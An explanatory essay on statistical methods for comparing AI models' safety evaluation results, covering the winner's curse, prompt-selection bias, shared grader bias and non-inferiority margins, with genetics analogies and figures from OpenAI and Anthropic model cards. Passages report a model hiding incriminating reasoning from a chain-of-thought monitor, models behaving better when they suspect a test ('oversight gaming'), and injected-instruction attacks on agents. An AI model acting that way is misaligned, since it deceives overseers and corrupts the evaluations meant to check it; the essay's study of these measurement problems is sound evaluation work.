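Even an equally weighted average can hide a serious loss. In the example where 111 cells improve by one point and one gets worse by ten, the average gain is still 0.9 points, with a z-score above 7. The pooled result correctly shows that the new model gives fewer harmful answers across the whole set of prompts, but it doesn't show the increased harm to people affected by the cell that got worse.

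Pooling also adds up any bias the cells share, such as a grader's slight preference for the new model's style. Adding prompts reduces random error but does not reduce this bias.

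## Exaggerated and spurious gains, and how to check them

A significant result can exaggerate a real gain or show a gain that does not exist. When a developer reports only the results that pass a threshold, the reported gains are exaggerated. Spurious gains can come from the choice of prompts or from a bias that affects every cell in the same direction. Multiple-comparison correction makes the exaggeration worse and does not remove either source of spurious gains.

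### The winner's curse

In the 112-cell example, every true gain is one point, but a measured gain has to reach about 4.5 points to be significant after Bonferroni correction. The rare cells that pass have an average measured gain of about 4.9 points, nearly five times the true gain. The new model really is better in those cells, but the published figures would greatly exaggerate the improvement, a bias statisticians call the winner's curse.

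A stricter threshold increases the exaggeration. Without correction, the cut-off is about 2.5 points and the significant gains average about 3.2. *Estimating the Total Number of Susceptibility Variants Underlying Complex Diseases* makes the same point about genetics, where the bias is worst in studies with low power and extreme thresholds. Using more prompts reduces the exaggeration. With 9,450 prompts per cell, enough for 80% power after correction, the significant gains would average about 1.1 points, because most cells would pass the threshold without a large upward sampling error.

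#### How large it was in genetics

*Statistical correction of the Winner's Curse explains replication variability* (Palmer and Pe'er, 2017) examined 100 GWAS papers that reported attempts to replicate 1,652 associations in new samples. If the original estimates had been accurate, about 1,498 (91%) should have had p-values below 0.05 in the new samples, but only 793 (48%) did.

Correcting the original estimates for the winner's curse lowered the prediction to 888 replications. The remaining gap came from papers that overstated the size of their replication samples or tested people of different ancestry. In the 39 papers with neither problem, the corrected estimates predicted 458 replications, and the researchers observed 457. Many of the failed replications were therefore to be expected if the effects were real but smaller than first reported.

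*The projack* describes a study of about 2,750 people that reported ten genetic variants associated with psoriasis, a skin disease. When the researchers tested these variants in 10,000 other people, all ten effects were smaller. The largest original effect shrank comparatively little, as expected for a result far above the threshold.

#### Correcting the estimates

Geneticists can also adjust the estimates without collecting new data. Forde, Hemani and Ferguson (2023), in *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner’s Curse*, compared several ways of doing so. One of them, conditional likelihood, looks for the true effect that best explains a result, given that the result had to pass the threshold:

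likelihood of μ = φ(z − μ) / probability that a test with true effect μ passes the threshold

Here, z is the observed z-score, μ is the true effect in standard errors, and φ is the height of the normal curve. In the 112-cell example, this method reduces a measured gain of 4.9 points to about one point, the correct value, but it reduces a gain of 5.5 points only to about 4.4. Chance could easily produce a 0.6-point difference between two measurements, so the corrected estimates are unstable. Forde and colleagues found that conditional likelihood performed poorly, especially in large studies.

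An empirical Bayes correction uses all the results, including those that missed the threshold:

corrected z = z + slope of ln p(z)

Here, p(z) is the distribution of z-scores across all the tests. The distribution is falling at high z-scores, so its slope is negative there and the formula lowers the estimate. As with a hierarchical model, knowing the distribution exactly would bring every estimate in the 112-cell example to the true gain. In practice, the analyst has to estimate the distribution from the results. This is difficult with a million variants and harder with 112 cells, because few results lie at the extremes, where the correction matters most.

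Forde and colleagues propose a bootstrap method that imitates the selection of the largest measured effects. The analyst treats the measured effects as true, adds new random noise to each and ranks the results. The effects that now rank highest tend to exceed the values they started from, and that excess shows how much to subtract from the effects that originally ranked highest. The method performed very competitively in their tests.

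### Prompts chosen because older models failed

Selecting prompts can create an apparent gain even when two models are equally safe. Suppose a developer has 10,000 candidate prompts, and each model fails on 500 of them.

| | New model safe | New model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model safe | 9,300 | 200 | 9,500 |
| Old model fails | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Total | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |

If the developer builds a benchmark from the 500 prompts that the old model failed, the old model scores 0%. The new model handles 200 of them safely and scores 40%. A benchmark built from the new model's failures gives the opposite result. On all 700 prompts that at least one model failed, both models score 29%.

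OpenAI built its Production Benchmarks around cases where "our existing models were not yet giving ideal responses". It warns that error rates on these tests do not represent ordinary use, but says the scores can help compare models. The calculation above shows that selecting cases this way can distort the comparison too. Here the distortion must be much smaller than 40 points, because the older models already pass most of the prompts.

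The size of the bias also depends on which model's failures the developer used. If both models in a comparison are newer than the benchmark, neither has the same disadvantage. If the prompts came from failures of GPT-5.4 or a closely related model, they would favour GPT-5.5, and its lower scores in six of nine categories would be harder to dismiss.

OpenAI's test of factual accuracy has a similar design. It uses conversations in which users of earlier models reported an error, and one of its two measures is whether a new model repeats that error. A model that made just as many errors, but different ones, would look better on this measure. The other measure counts any factual error in the response, so it is less vulnerable to this problem, although the conversations are still ones in which older models failed.

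#### The held-out attacker

Selection has a much larger effect on results from the fixed set of jailbreaks that OpenAI used to test GPT-6 Astra, because the prompts targeted earlier GPT models. OpenAI says it expected the earlier models to score poorly.

Astra might also have learned to recognise the style of the attackers that OpenAI used in its training. To check this, OpenAI took half of the prompts in each evaluation from a held-out attacker, which had produced no training data. Given its overall scores, Astra must have resisted many of these unfamiliar attacks. For example, it refused 91.5% of cyber requests, so even if it refused every prompt from the other attackers, it must have refused at least about 83% of the held-out attacker's.

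The held-out attacker's prompts also targeted past models, so comparing Astra with older models on them is not fair. Attackers that adapt to whichever model they face provide a better comparison. OpenAI ran such a test with attackers that change strategy during a conversation and were quite different from the ones in Astra's training. Astra again did better than earlier models.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, provided another comparison using 1,810 attacks from competitions held in early 2026. The attacks hide instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working. With 15 attempts per scenario, their estimated success rate was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models came out after the competitions, so the attacks were probably not aimed at either. However, OpenAI says Astra had safeguards enabled but doesn't say whether GPT-5.6 Sol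 did, and a difference in safeguards may have widened the gap.

### Biases that every cell shares

Pooling many cells makes small biases detectable as well as small gains. Suppose two models are equally safe and disagree on 5% of prompts, but the automated grader is slightly biased toward the new model's style and wrongly flags fewer of its safe answers. This lowers the new model's measured failure rate by 0.3 points in every cell.

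| Prompts | Standard error (points) | Apparent gain in standard errors | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 (one cell) | 1.29 | 0.2 | 0.82 |
| 33,600 (all 112 cells) | 0.12 | 2.5 | 0.01 |
| 336,000 | 0.04 | 7.8 | less than 0.0000000001 |

The bias is too small to detect in a single cell but statistically significant in the pooled result. Ten times as much data would make the false gain look almost certain. Changing graders between models can also produce a false gain. If a stricter grader scored the old model, the difference in strictness will look like progress.

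Answer length is a known source of bias in OpenAI's health tests, because longer answers have more chances to meet the grading criteria. GPT-5.5 scored 5.3 points higher than GPT-5.4 on HealthBench Professional, a test based on clinicians' use of AI, but it also wrote longer answers. After OpenAI deducted 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, the gain was 3.7 points, so length accounted for about 30% of the original gain.

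A bias can also make a new model look worse. GPT-5.5 appeared to fabricate facts more often than GPT-5.4 in conversations based on real use. OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from the conversations had caused false alarms, possibly more for one model than for the other.

#### A monitor that reads the model's reasoning

In a simulation of coding work at OpenAI, Astra was flagged for serious misaligned behaviour about 53% less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor judged behaviour by reading each model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. But OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Some of the drop in flags could therefore be due to the monitor seeing less evidence of misbehaviour. Astra also caused far fewer harmful outcomes in simulated workplaces, which suggests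 that at least part of the improvement was real.

#### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it suspects that someone is testing it. Suppose two models both misbehave in 5% of cases when they suspect nothing and in 1% when they suspect a test. The old model suspects a test in 20% of the evaluation's prompts, and the new one in 60%. Their measured rates would be:

old model: 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 1% = 4.2%

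new model: 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 1% = 2.6%

The new model would appear 1.6 points safer, although both models would behave identically with users who did not make them suspicious. If the two models' suspicions differed in this way across the whole evaluation, the false gain would appear in every cell.

OpenAI lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of its alignment results for Astra. It looks for "metagaming", where a model's chain of thought discusses how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. OpenAI calls it "oversight gaming" when the model acts on such reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. These measures can detect only what the model writes down, so they would miss a model that suspected a test without mentioning it.

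More realistic tests can reduce the problem. For its coding simulation with GPT-5.5, OpenAI built a tool that imitates the responses of outside systems. It then showed GPT-5.4 pairs of real and simulated records and asked which was real. GPT-5.4 chose correctly 52.5% of the time, barely better than guessing. This is encouraging, but another model might notice clues that GPT-5.4 missed.

In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) argue that claims about evaluation awareness need explicit test conditions, denominators and scoring procedures. A count of how often a model mentions testing does not by itself show how much its behaviour changed.

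### How a shared bias misled geneticists

The equivalent problem in genetics is population stratification, where groups differ in both their DNA and a trait, but the DNA differences do not cause the trait. *Why structure matters* (Barton, Hermisson and Nordborg, 2019) uses the example of skill with chopsticks. A worldwide GWAS of this skill would mostly find variants that happen to be more or less common in East Asia, where people grow up using chopsticks.

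#### Detecting stratification

Geneticists usually adjust for ancestry with principal components, which summarise the main patterns of genetic difference between people in a study. To check for remaining bias, they can calculate the genomic inflation factor, which compares the typical test statistic across the genome with the value expected by chance. A value above 1 could indicate stratification, but thousands of small true effects would also raise it.

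LD score regression helps to distinguish these explanations. A variant's LD score measures how strongly it is correlated with its neighbours. Variants with high scores pick up more of the true effects around them, so real effects produce larger test statistics at high scores. Stratification tends to raise test statistics regardless of the score. Researchers fit a straight line:

expected test statistic = intercept + slope × LD score

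*Rare coding variants in CHRNB2 reduce the likelihood of smoking* explains that an intercept of 1 suggests that any inflation comes entirely from many real effects. In *Genome-wide analysis in over 1 million individuals of European ancestry*, the inflation factor for systolic blood pressure was 1.82 and the intercept was about 1.23. The researchers concluded that most of the inflation came from real effects.

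The intercept is an imperfect guide. *Family-GWAS reveals effects of environment and mating on genetic associations* found intercepts above 1 for 15 traits even in estimates from family data, which should largely exclude stratification. Unsuitable reference data and unusual patterns of genetic effects can also raise the intercept.

Comparing siblings is a stronger check. They have the same ancestry, and chance determines which of them inherits a particular letter from a parent. If the sibling with the letter tends to be taller, differences between populations cannot explain it. *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects* (Howe, Nivard and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to 178,076 siblings. The estimated genetic effects on height were 10% smaller than in an ordinary GWAS of the same people, and those on education were 47% smaller.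 Stratification was only one possible reason, since parents' genes also affect the home their children grow up in.

#### The apparent selection for height

Northern Europeans are taller on average than southern Europeans. Starting in 2012, a series of studies reported that DNA letters associated with greater height were more common in the north, and that the pattern was too strong to be chance. Researchers concluded that natural selection had favoured height. Most of the studies used estimates from GIANT, a consortium that had combined 79 GWAS with a total of 253,288 people.

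Two teams repeated the analyses in 2019 with data from the UK Biobank, whose participants have more similar ancestry than GIANT's. *Polygenic adaptation on height is overestimated due to uncorrected stratification* (Sohail, Maier and colleagues, 2019) tested, across about 4.5 million variants, whether letters with stronger evidence of increasing height had also become more common in Britain over the past few thousand years. With GIANT's estimates, the correlation was only 0.078, but the p-value was 1.55 × 10⁻⁶⁵. With the UK Biobank's, the correlation was close to zero and the p-value was 0.077.

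The two sets of estimates were otherwise very similar, with a genetic correlation of 0.94. GIANT's estimates were slightly biased towards DNA letters common in northern Europe, probably because GIANT had not fully separated the effects of DNA from those of environment. The bias was too small to matter for any one variant, but its direction was consistent across the genome. Results from the two datasets agreed better when Sohail and colleagues used only variants that had passed genome-wide significance. The weaker associations had added real information about height, but also more of the bias.

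Berg, Harpak and colleagues (2019) independently reached the same conclusion in *Reduced signal for polygenic adaptation of height in UK Biobank* and explained why earlier checks had failed. Researchers had confirmed the evidence for selection with data from siblings, but a computational bug had left those estimates strongly affected by population structure. Once the bug was fixed, the evidence disappeared from the sibling data too. An earlier team had used LD score regression as a safeguard and had also found signs of strong selection.

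Later work has not fully settled whether selection affected height. Howe and colleagues still found evidence of selection for greater height in their sibling data. *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians* instead attributes the height difference between northern and southern Europe to differing amounts of Eurasian steppe ancestry.

Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, studied the DNA of 15,836 ancient people. An ordinary analysis showed that genetic predictions of height changed over time, with a p-value of 7 × 10⁻¹⁵⁹. After they corrected for population structure, the p-value was 0.21. Even if selection had some effect on height, the first p-value was so small largely because of bias. They did find strong evidence of selection on several other traits.

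### Testing a gain again

#### Fresh prompts

The most direct check on a surprising gain is to test it again on new prompts. The developer selected the cell because of its first result, so only the second result gives an unbiased estimate. If the developer retests ten cells, the second round needs correction for only ten tests instead of 112.

The second test needs enough prompts to detect the gain that probably exists, which may be much smaller than the one first measured. A developer who believed the 4.9-point gain in the 112-cell example would calculate that about 160 prompts gave 80% power. Because the true gain is one point, 160 prompts would give about 8% power, and the developer would probably conclude that the improvement wasn't real. Reaching 80% power would take about 3,900 prompts.

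#### Splitting the data

A developer who cannot get more prompts can split the existing ones at random, using one half to select cells and the other to test them. In the 112-cell example, each cell would have 150 prompts in each half. The ten best cells would show gains averaging about 4.3 points in the selection half, but only about one point in the test half.

Splitting the prompts in half raises each cell's standard error by 41%, and Forde and colleagues list lower power and noisier estimates as major disadvantages of the method in genetics. The developer also has to keep all translations of a prompt, and all prompts from the same template, in the same half. Otherwise, chance errors from the selection half will carry over into the test.

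Splitting the data cannot reveal a bias that affects both halves. If one grader scores all the answers, any bias it has toward the new model will appear in both halves.

#### Decisions made in advance

For jailbreak tests, an analysis plan like those used in clinical trials should also set the number of attempts. Suppose each attempt succeeds 4% of the time against the old model and 2% against the new one, and attempts are independent. With one attempt, the gap is two percentage points. With 15, attackers succeed at least once against the old model 46% of the time and against the new one 26%, a gap of 20 points. Both gaps are correct, but a developer could report whichever looked better. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend specifying the number of attempts beforehand and recording the exact versions of models and tests.

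#### Reporting every cell

Leaving out results can create a spurious gain even when every published figure is accurately reported. If two models had the same true score in each of 112 cells and the developer published only the ten most favourable results, those ten would show an average gain of about 2.3 points. Readers could see the problem if the other 102 results were in an appendix.

Published research often lacks the information needed to judge such results. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Yu and colleagues found that only 34% of 210 safety benchmarks specify which risks they leave out. These gaps make selective reporting hard to detect, but the figures do not measure how often developers hide unfavourable results.

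Developers also stop reporting tests for defensible reasons. OpenAI dropped two tests of resistance to malicious instructions because recent models had nearly perfect scores. Such tests can no longer show much improvement, but they could still reveal a decline, so a developer could keep running them and briefly report the scores.

#### Tests with different biases

A simple way to look for bias is to compare a model with itself, because any consistent difference must come from the method. OpenAI did something similar when it had GPT-5.4 answer real user conversations again and compared the new answers with its original ones. The measured rates of unsafe content differed, and OpenAI acknowledged that its estimates sometimes had significant biases. This check would not catch a grader that prefers one model's style, because both sets of answers come from the same model.

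Outside evaluators can help if they use their own prompts and graders. Rerunning the developer's test with the same grader would reveal mistakes in how it was run, but would reproduce the grader's bias. Ulurmak and Kurban note that organisations use different judges, attack methods and numbers of attempts, which makes their scores hard to compare. An outside evaluator therefore needs to test both the old and the new model instead of relying on the developer's score for either.

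Akbari and colleagues used this principle to check their evidence of selection on traits other than height. They repeated some analyses with genetic effects estimated in East Asia, where population structure is unrelated to that of ancient West Eurasia, so a bias in the European estimates was unlikely to reappear. For an AI model, the closest equivalent would be a gain that persists on an independently written set of prompts, with responses graded by people who do not know which model wrote them.

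## What a report must show before it says nothing got worse

A drop in a score may be a real loss even if it is not statistically significant, and multiple-comparison correction makes more real losses non-significant. Before saying that a model did not get worse, a developer needs evidence that rules out a serious loss. OpenAI reported no such evidence when it judged GPT-5.5 "on par", and some of Anthropic's results are also easy to misread as evidence of no change.

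### A five-point fall in child safety

In Anthropic's multi-turn tests, another Claude model plays a user who tries to steer the tested model towards harm over a long conversation. The score is the share of conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout. In the child-safety tests without a system prompt (standing instructions to the model), Fable 5.1 scored 84% (± 6%) and Mythos 5 scored 89% (± 5%). Anthropic described its multi-turn child-safety results as "within the margin of error" compared with recently released models.

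If the ± figures are 95% margins and the two sets of conversations are independent, the margin for the difference is √(6² + 5²), or 7.8 points. The 95% interval for the change therefore runs from a loss of about 13 points to a gain of about 3, and the p-value is 0.21. The data are consistent with no change, but also with Fable 5.1 failing more than twice as often as Mythos 5.

The standard error of the difference is about 4 points, so the minimum detectable effect is about 11 points. The table shows how often a test of this size would miss smaller and larger losses. The last column applies a Bonferroni correction for ten risk areas, the number Anthropic tested this way for Claude Opus 4.6.

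| True loss | Missed at the 0.05 cut-off | Missed after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 76% | 94% |
| 10 points | 29% | 62% |
| 15 points | 4% | 17% |

Readers sometimes check whether the two models' intervals overlap, but this requires a larger gap than an uncorrected test does. With margins of error of 6 and 5 points, the intervals stop overlapping only at a gap of 11 points, while a gap of 7.8 points is already significant in an uncorrected test.

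#### What the ± probably means

Another Anthropic test suggests that the ± figures are 95% margins. If they were standard errors, the interval would be twice as wide. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes a multi-turn test on elections with 12 scenarios, each run ten times. Mythos 5 scored 93% (± 5%). For 120 independent conversations, the standard error would be 2.3 points and the 95% margin 4.6 points, which rounds to 5. The other margins in that table fit the same calculation. If Anthropic also uses this convention for single-turn requests, the 1.67-point fall from Opus 5 to Fable 5.1 would remain significant after correction for eight comparisons.

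The child-safety margins correspond to roughly 150 conversations per model. Anthropic runs each test case ten times, and some cases are harder than others, so the conversations are not independent tests.

#### What pairing would change

Anthropic cannot match individual conversations between models. According to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, most test cases start with a fixed message, but a model writes the user's later messages. In the Opus 4.6 tests, Anthropic also randomly varied the simulated user's persona and tone. Anthropic could still compare two models' average scores on each test case.

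A paired analysis helps more when the same test cases are hard for both models. Suppose a fifth of the variance in each model's results comes from differences in difficulty between cases. If each case is equally hard for both models, pairing would narrow the interval slightly, to between a loss of 12 points and a gain of 2. If a case's difficulty for one model is unrelated to its difficulty for the other, the correct interval would run from a loss of 18 points to a gain of 8. Both intervals include zero and a loss of 10 points.

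#### Similar results in other cards

Several other comparisons in Anthropic's cards are just as uncertain. The intervals below use the same calculation.

| Multi-turn test | Models compared | Change (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety | Mythos 5 and Fable 5.1 | −5 | −13 to +3 |
| Child safety | Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 | +4 | −3 to +11 |
| Suicide and self-harm | Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 | −11 | −24 to +2 |
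| Suicide and self-harm | Mythos 5 and Fable 5.1 | +6 | −14 to +26 |

Anthropic described Mythos 5's four-point gain as an improvement, "though within the margin of error", but did not describe Fable 5.1's five-point loss as a decline. It did call the 11-point loss "a non-statistically significant regression", so readers could at least see which way the score moved.

Reading the conversations can reveal a problem that the statistics miss. Anthropic found no significant difference between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 in any of the ten risk areas, but it traced a small decline on biology to particular test cases about reverse genetics and animal disease models, which Opus 4.6 failed more consistently. A pattern like this is worth investigating whatever the p-value for the whole category.

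### Testing whether a model is worse

An ordinary significance test treats the two models as equal unless the data show otherwise. A non-inferiority test instead starts from the assumption that the new model is unacceptably worse, and the developer needs enough evidence to reject it.

The developer begins by choosing a margin, M, the largest loss that would not matter in practice. If the change is the new model's score minus the old one's, the hypotheses are:

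null hypothesis: true change ≤ −M

alternative: true change > −M

The developer then calculates a confidence interval for the change. If the whole interval lies above −M, the developer can reject the null hypothesis and report that the new model is not worse by M or more. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), which compares methods for making automated decisions, uses a 95% interval, so a model that is worse by exactly M has a 2.5% chance of passing. Other papers use a 90% interval, which raises that chance to 5%.

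An equivalence test also rules out a gain larger than the margin. It consists of two one-sided tests, one against a loss of M and one against a gain of M, and both must succeed. This means the whole confidence interval must lie between −M and +M. An equivalence test is needed when a change in either direction would be a problem, for example if a developer claims that a faster version of a model behaves like the original. A non-inferiority test is enough for a claim that safety did not decline.

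The table shows how to read different intervals with a margin of three points.

| 95% interval for the change | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −2 to +2 | Any loss is smaller than the margin |
| −2.5 to −0.5 | The new model is worse, but by less than the margin |
| −13 to +3 | Inconclusive |
| −12 to −4 | The new model is worse by more than the margin |

Large tests often produce results like the one in the second row, where a difference is statistically significant but within the margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, used a margin of ten points to test whether the two versions were equally hard. Four of the 12 models tested for equivalence had significantly different scores in the two languages, but those four gaps were at most 4.8 points, and all 12 models passed.

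The child-safety comparison belongs in the third row. With a 95% interval, Fable 5.1 would pass only if the margin were about 13 points.

#### How large the test has to be

Suppose two models both respond appropriately in 89% of child-safety conversations. The table shows how many independent conversations per model would give an 80% chance of passing an unpaired non-inferiority test.

| Margin | Conversations per model |
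|---|---|
| 10 points | 154 |
| 5 points | 615 |
| 3 points | 1,710 |
| 2 points | 3,840 |

Anthropic's test is therefore about the right size to rule out a ten-point loss if the models are equally safe. Ruling out a three-point loss would take more than ten times as many conversations. Non-inferiority tests give developers a reason to collect more conversations, because too little data makes the result inconclusive instead of reassuring.

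*How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* reports "no detectable difference" in the kinds of disagreement between annotators, and adds that the tests had high power to detect effects large enough to matter. This is much more informative than a non-significant result alone, although a confidence interval would also show which effects the data rule out.

### Choosing the margin

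A developer who can choose any margin can make almost any model pass, so the choice needs a justification that does not depend on the results.

Drug trials often use non-inferiority tests when an effective treatment already exists and giving patients a placebo would be unethical. Sponsors usually base the margin, the loss of benefit the trial must rule out, on the existing drug's benefit over a placebo in earlier trials. If the existing drug prevents at least ten deaths per hundred patients, a new drug that prevented ten fewer might be useless, so the margin must be below ten. Sponsors then reduce it to the largest loss that would be medically acceptable, often no more than half the original benefit. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* notes that regulators also expect sponsors to set the margin before seeing the data.

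Requiring a new model to preserve only half of the benefit would be far too lenient for most AI safety tests. Suppose safety training reduced a model's rate of harmful answers from 60% to 5%. A new model could then pass while giving harmful answers to about a third of requests. The margin has to depend on how much additional harm people would accept.

#### Margins in recent AI papers

*Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) tests whether compressed coding models perform as well as less compressed versions. Its margin is three points, or about 16 of 542 tasks. The paper justifies this margin by comparing it with the gain from using a larger model, which was at least 5.2 points. It also checks that its main conclusions hold for any margin from 2.6 to 3.1 points.

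*SafeStart* also uses a three-point margin, for changes in the rate of harmful responses when a model runs more cheaply. Rerunning an unchanged model could move that rate by almost as much, so a much smaller margin would have been difficult to use. But noise in a test is a poor reason to accept more harm. If the largest acceptable increase is smaller than the noise, the evaluator needs more prompts or repeated runs.

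The same constraint applies to *Confidence Is Not a Promise*. Its paired comparisons are precise to about one point in either direction, and it treats two points as the smallest margin they can support. It recommends a smaller margin when a wrong action is much worse than having a person review the case, but that would require a larger test.

*PRISM* (2026), a study of ways to change the behaviour of models that use software tools, added a seven-point margin at a reviewer's suggestion, after the main results were known. All five comparisons fell within it. The paper labels the analysis exploratory because nobody had independently established that a seven-point difference was negligible.

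An evaluator can avoid choosing a margin by reporting the smallest one that the data support. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this in a study of what language models can report about their own internal computation. With more than 11,000 paired trials, even a trivial effect would be statistically significant, so the paper reports how large the effect could plausibly be. For the child-safety test, an evaluator could report that the data rule out a loss of more than about 13 points, and readers could decide whether that was good enough.

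#### Rare failures

A small margin in percentage points can allow a large increase in rare failures. In one test with about 70,000 harmful prompts, 99.18% of Opus 4.6's responses were harmless, compared with 99.28% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic reported that the difference was statistically significant but found no meaningful difference in safety when it examined the responses. It did not state a margin alongside this judgement.

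The new model would easily have passed with a margin of half a percentage point, since the 95% interval for the loss runs from about 0.04 to 0.16 points. But that margin would have allowed failures to rise by almost 70% from their original rate of 0.72%. They actually rose to 0.82%, a relative increase of 14%. When failures are rare, developers should also set a limit on the relative increase.

#### Losses that accumulate

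Small losses can add up across releases even if every model passes. If each release may score up to three points below the last, four releases could lose almost 12 points. Developers can prevent this by comparing every new model with the same older one, or by setting a minimum score.

Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model, scored 92% (± 3%) on the same kind of child-safety test as Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 scored eight points lower, with an interval of 1 to 15 points lower and a p-value of 0.02. But Sonnet 4.6 had the best score of the seven older models in Anthropic's recent tables, so picking it for the comparison calls for a correction. After a Bonferroni correction for seven comparisons, the difference is no longer significant, though it still gives Anthropic a reason to run a larger test.

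#### Who should choose

Developers know their tests best, but they benefit from wide margins. Outside experts on each subject could set the margins, or a developer could publish them with the next model's primary outcomes in the previous model's card. Anthropic's internal policy experts write its test cases and are well placed to judge what a five-point loss would mean in practice. Publishing their reasoning would let child-protection organisations or regulators challenge it.

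### When every category has to pass

To show that no category got worse by more than the margin, a developer has to run a non-inferiority test in every category, and every test must pass. Because every test must pass, no multiple-comparison correction is necessary, as with the migraine drug that has to relieve two symptoms.

Suppose the new model is worse by at least the margin in one of nine categories. The developer can falsely report that nothing got worse only if that category passes its test by mistake, which has at most a 2.5% chance. However the tests are related, the other eight cannot increase this chance, because the claim requires all nine categories to pass. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) uses this rule, which statisticians call an intersection-union test, to check a combined error detector against several simpler ones. In its non-inferiority tests,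 every comparison must rule out a loss of 0.02 or more on the paper's performance measure.

A developer that reports whichever categories pass needs to correct for multiple comparisons again. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* tests four model sizes and applies Holm's procedure so that each size can support its own conclusion. Two sizes missed the 0.05 cut-off, with corrected p-values of 0.051. *Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, 2026) uses Holm's procedure for claims that models' responses to false corrections differ between conditions, and paired equivalence tests for claims that they do not differ.

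Requiring every test to pass lowers overall power, as it does in drug trials. If the models are equally safe and each of nine independent tests has 80% power, the chance of passing all nine is 0.8⁹, or 13%. Raising that chance to 80% would require about 97.5% power in each test, which takes roughly twice as many prompts per category. For the 112 cells, an 80% chance of passing all of them would take about three times as many prompts per cell. Tests that share prompts tend to pass or fail together, so their chance of all passing is usually higher than if they were independent.

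A developer that cannot do this could make a more limited claim. It could use a narrow margin for the overall rate of harmful answers and a wider one for each category, then list the categories where the result was inconclusive. This would be more useful than saying only that most changes were not significant.

### Severity

Even a narrow margin can miss an increase in harm if the test counts every failure equally. Anthropic acknowledged in its card for Claude Opus 4.5 that its multi-turn grading does not distinguish minor from severe failures. A model could keep the same score while replacing ten overly detailed answers with ten seriously dangerous ones.

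For Fable 5.1, Anthropic's reviewers supplied some of the missing information. The model reliably refused clearly abusive requests, but in some longer conversations it accepted an academic or protective reason for asking about grooming and gave specific details of the tactics. Anthropic judged that this would not meaningfully help an abuser, because similar information appears in material written to protect children. The model scored 100% with the system prompt from Anthropic's own chat service, so the possible decline mainly concerns businesses that build products on the model without similar instructions.

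Developers can account for severity by giving worse failures more weight. This makes the score a better measure of harm but also noisier, because a few severe cases can dominate it. Developers can instead test severe failures separately, with a much smaller margin.

Small margins for rare events require very large tests. If a model has no severe failures in n independent conversations, the 95% upper limit on its true rate of severe failure is about 3 / n. A perfect record over 150 conversations is therefore consistent with a rate of one in 50. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 conversations with no severe failures. For the most dangerous subjects, developers may learn more from expert attackers and from reading near-misses than from a longer automated test.

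### Different standards for gains and losses

Missing a real decline usually does more harm than investigating a false alarm, so there is little reason to allow both mistakes the same 5% error rate. A false claim of improvement can also do harm, because customers may rely on the model too much.

Suppose investigating an alarm takes an engineer three days, and missing a real loss does as much damage as wasting 150 days. Investigating is then worthwhile whenever the probability of a real loss is above 3 / 150, or 2%, which could be the case even when the p-value is well above 0.05.

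The next table applies several alarm thresholds to the 112-cell grid, with 300 prompts per cell and models that disagree on 5% of prompts. The p-values are one-sided because an alarm responds only to losses.

| Threshold for an alarm | Chance of detecting a three-point loss in one cell | False alarms if nothing changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 93% | 22 |
| 0.05 | 75% | 5.6 |
| 0.01 | 50% | 1.1 |
| 0.00045 (Bonferroni) | 16% | 0.05 |

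Lenient alarms waste reviewers' time. At the 0.20 threshold, if one cell had got worse, only about one alarm in 25 would be real. Reviewers who keep finding nothing may start to dismiss alarms without checking them properly. Engineers might also try to fix problems that do not exist, and in doing so make the model refuse more harmless requests.

Retesting would leave reviewers far fewer cases to read. The developer could flag cells at the 0.20 threshold, test each on 300 new prompts, and keep only those with a p-value below 0.05 the second time. This would take about 6,700 extra prompts, a fifth of the original number. On average, about 1.1 false alarms would remain, the same as with a single test at 0.01, but the chance of detecting the three-point loss would be 70% instead of 50%. For the most severe harms, reviewers might still want to look at every cell flagged in the first round.

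Requiring less evidence to flag a loss than to claim a gain puts a new model at a disadvantage. Some of OpenAI's comparisons also used different standards for gains and losses, but they were misleading because those standards favoured its new models. A developer can also commit to both standards before seeing any results.
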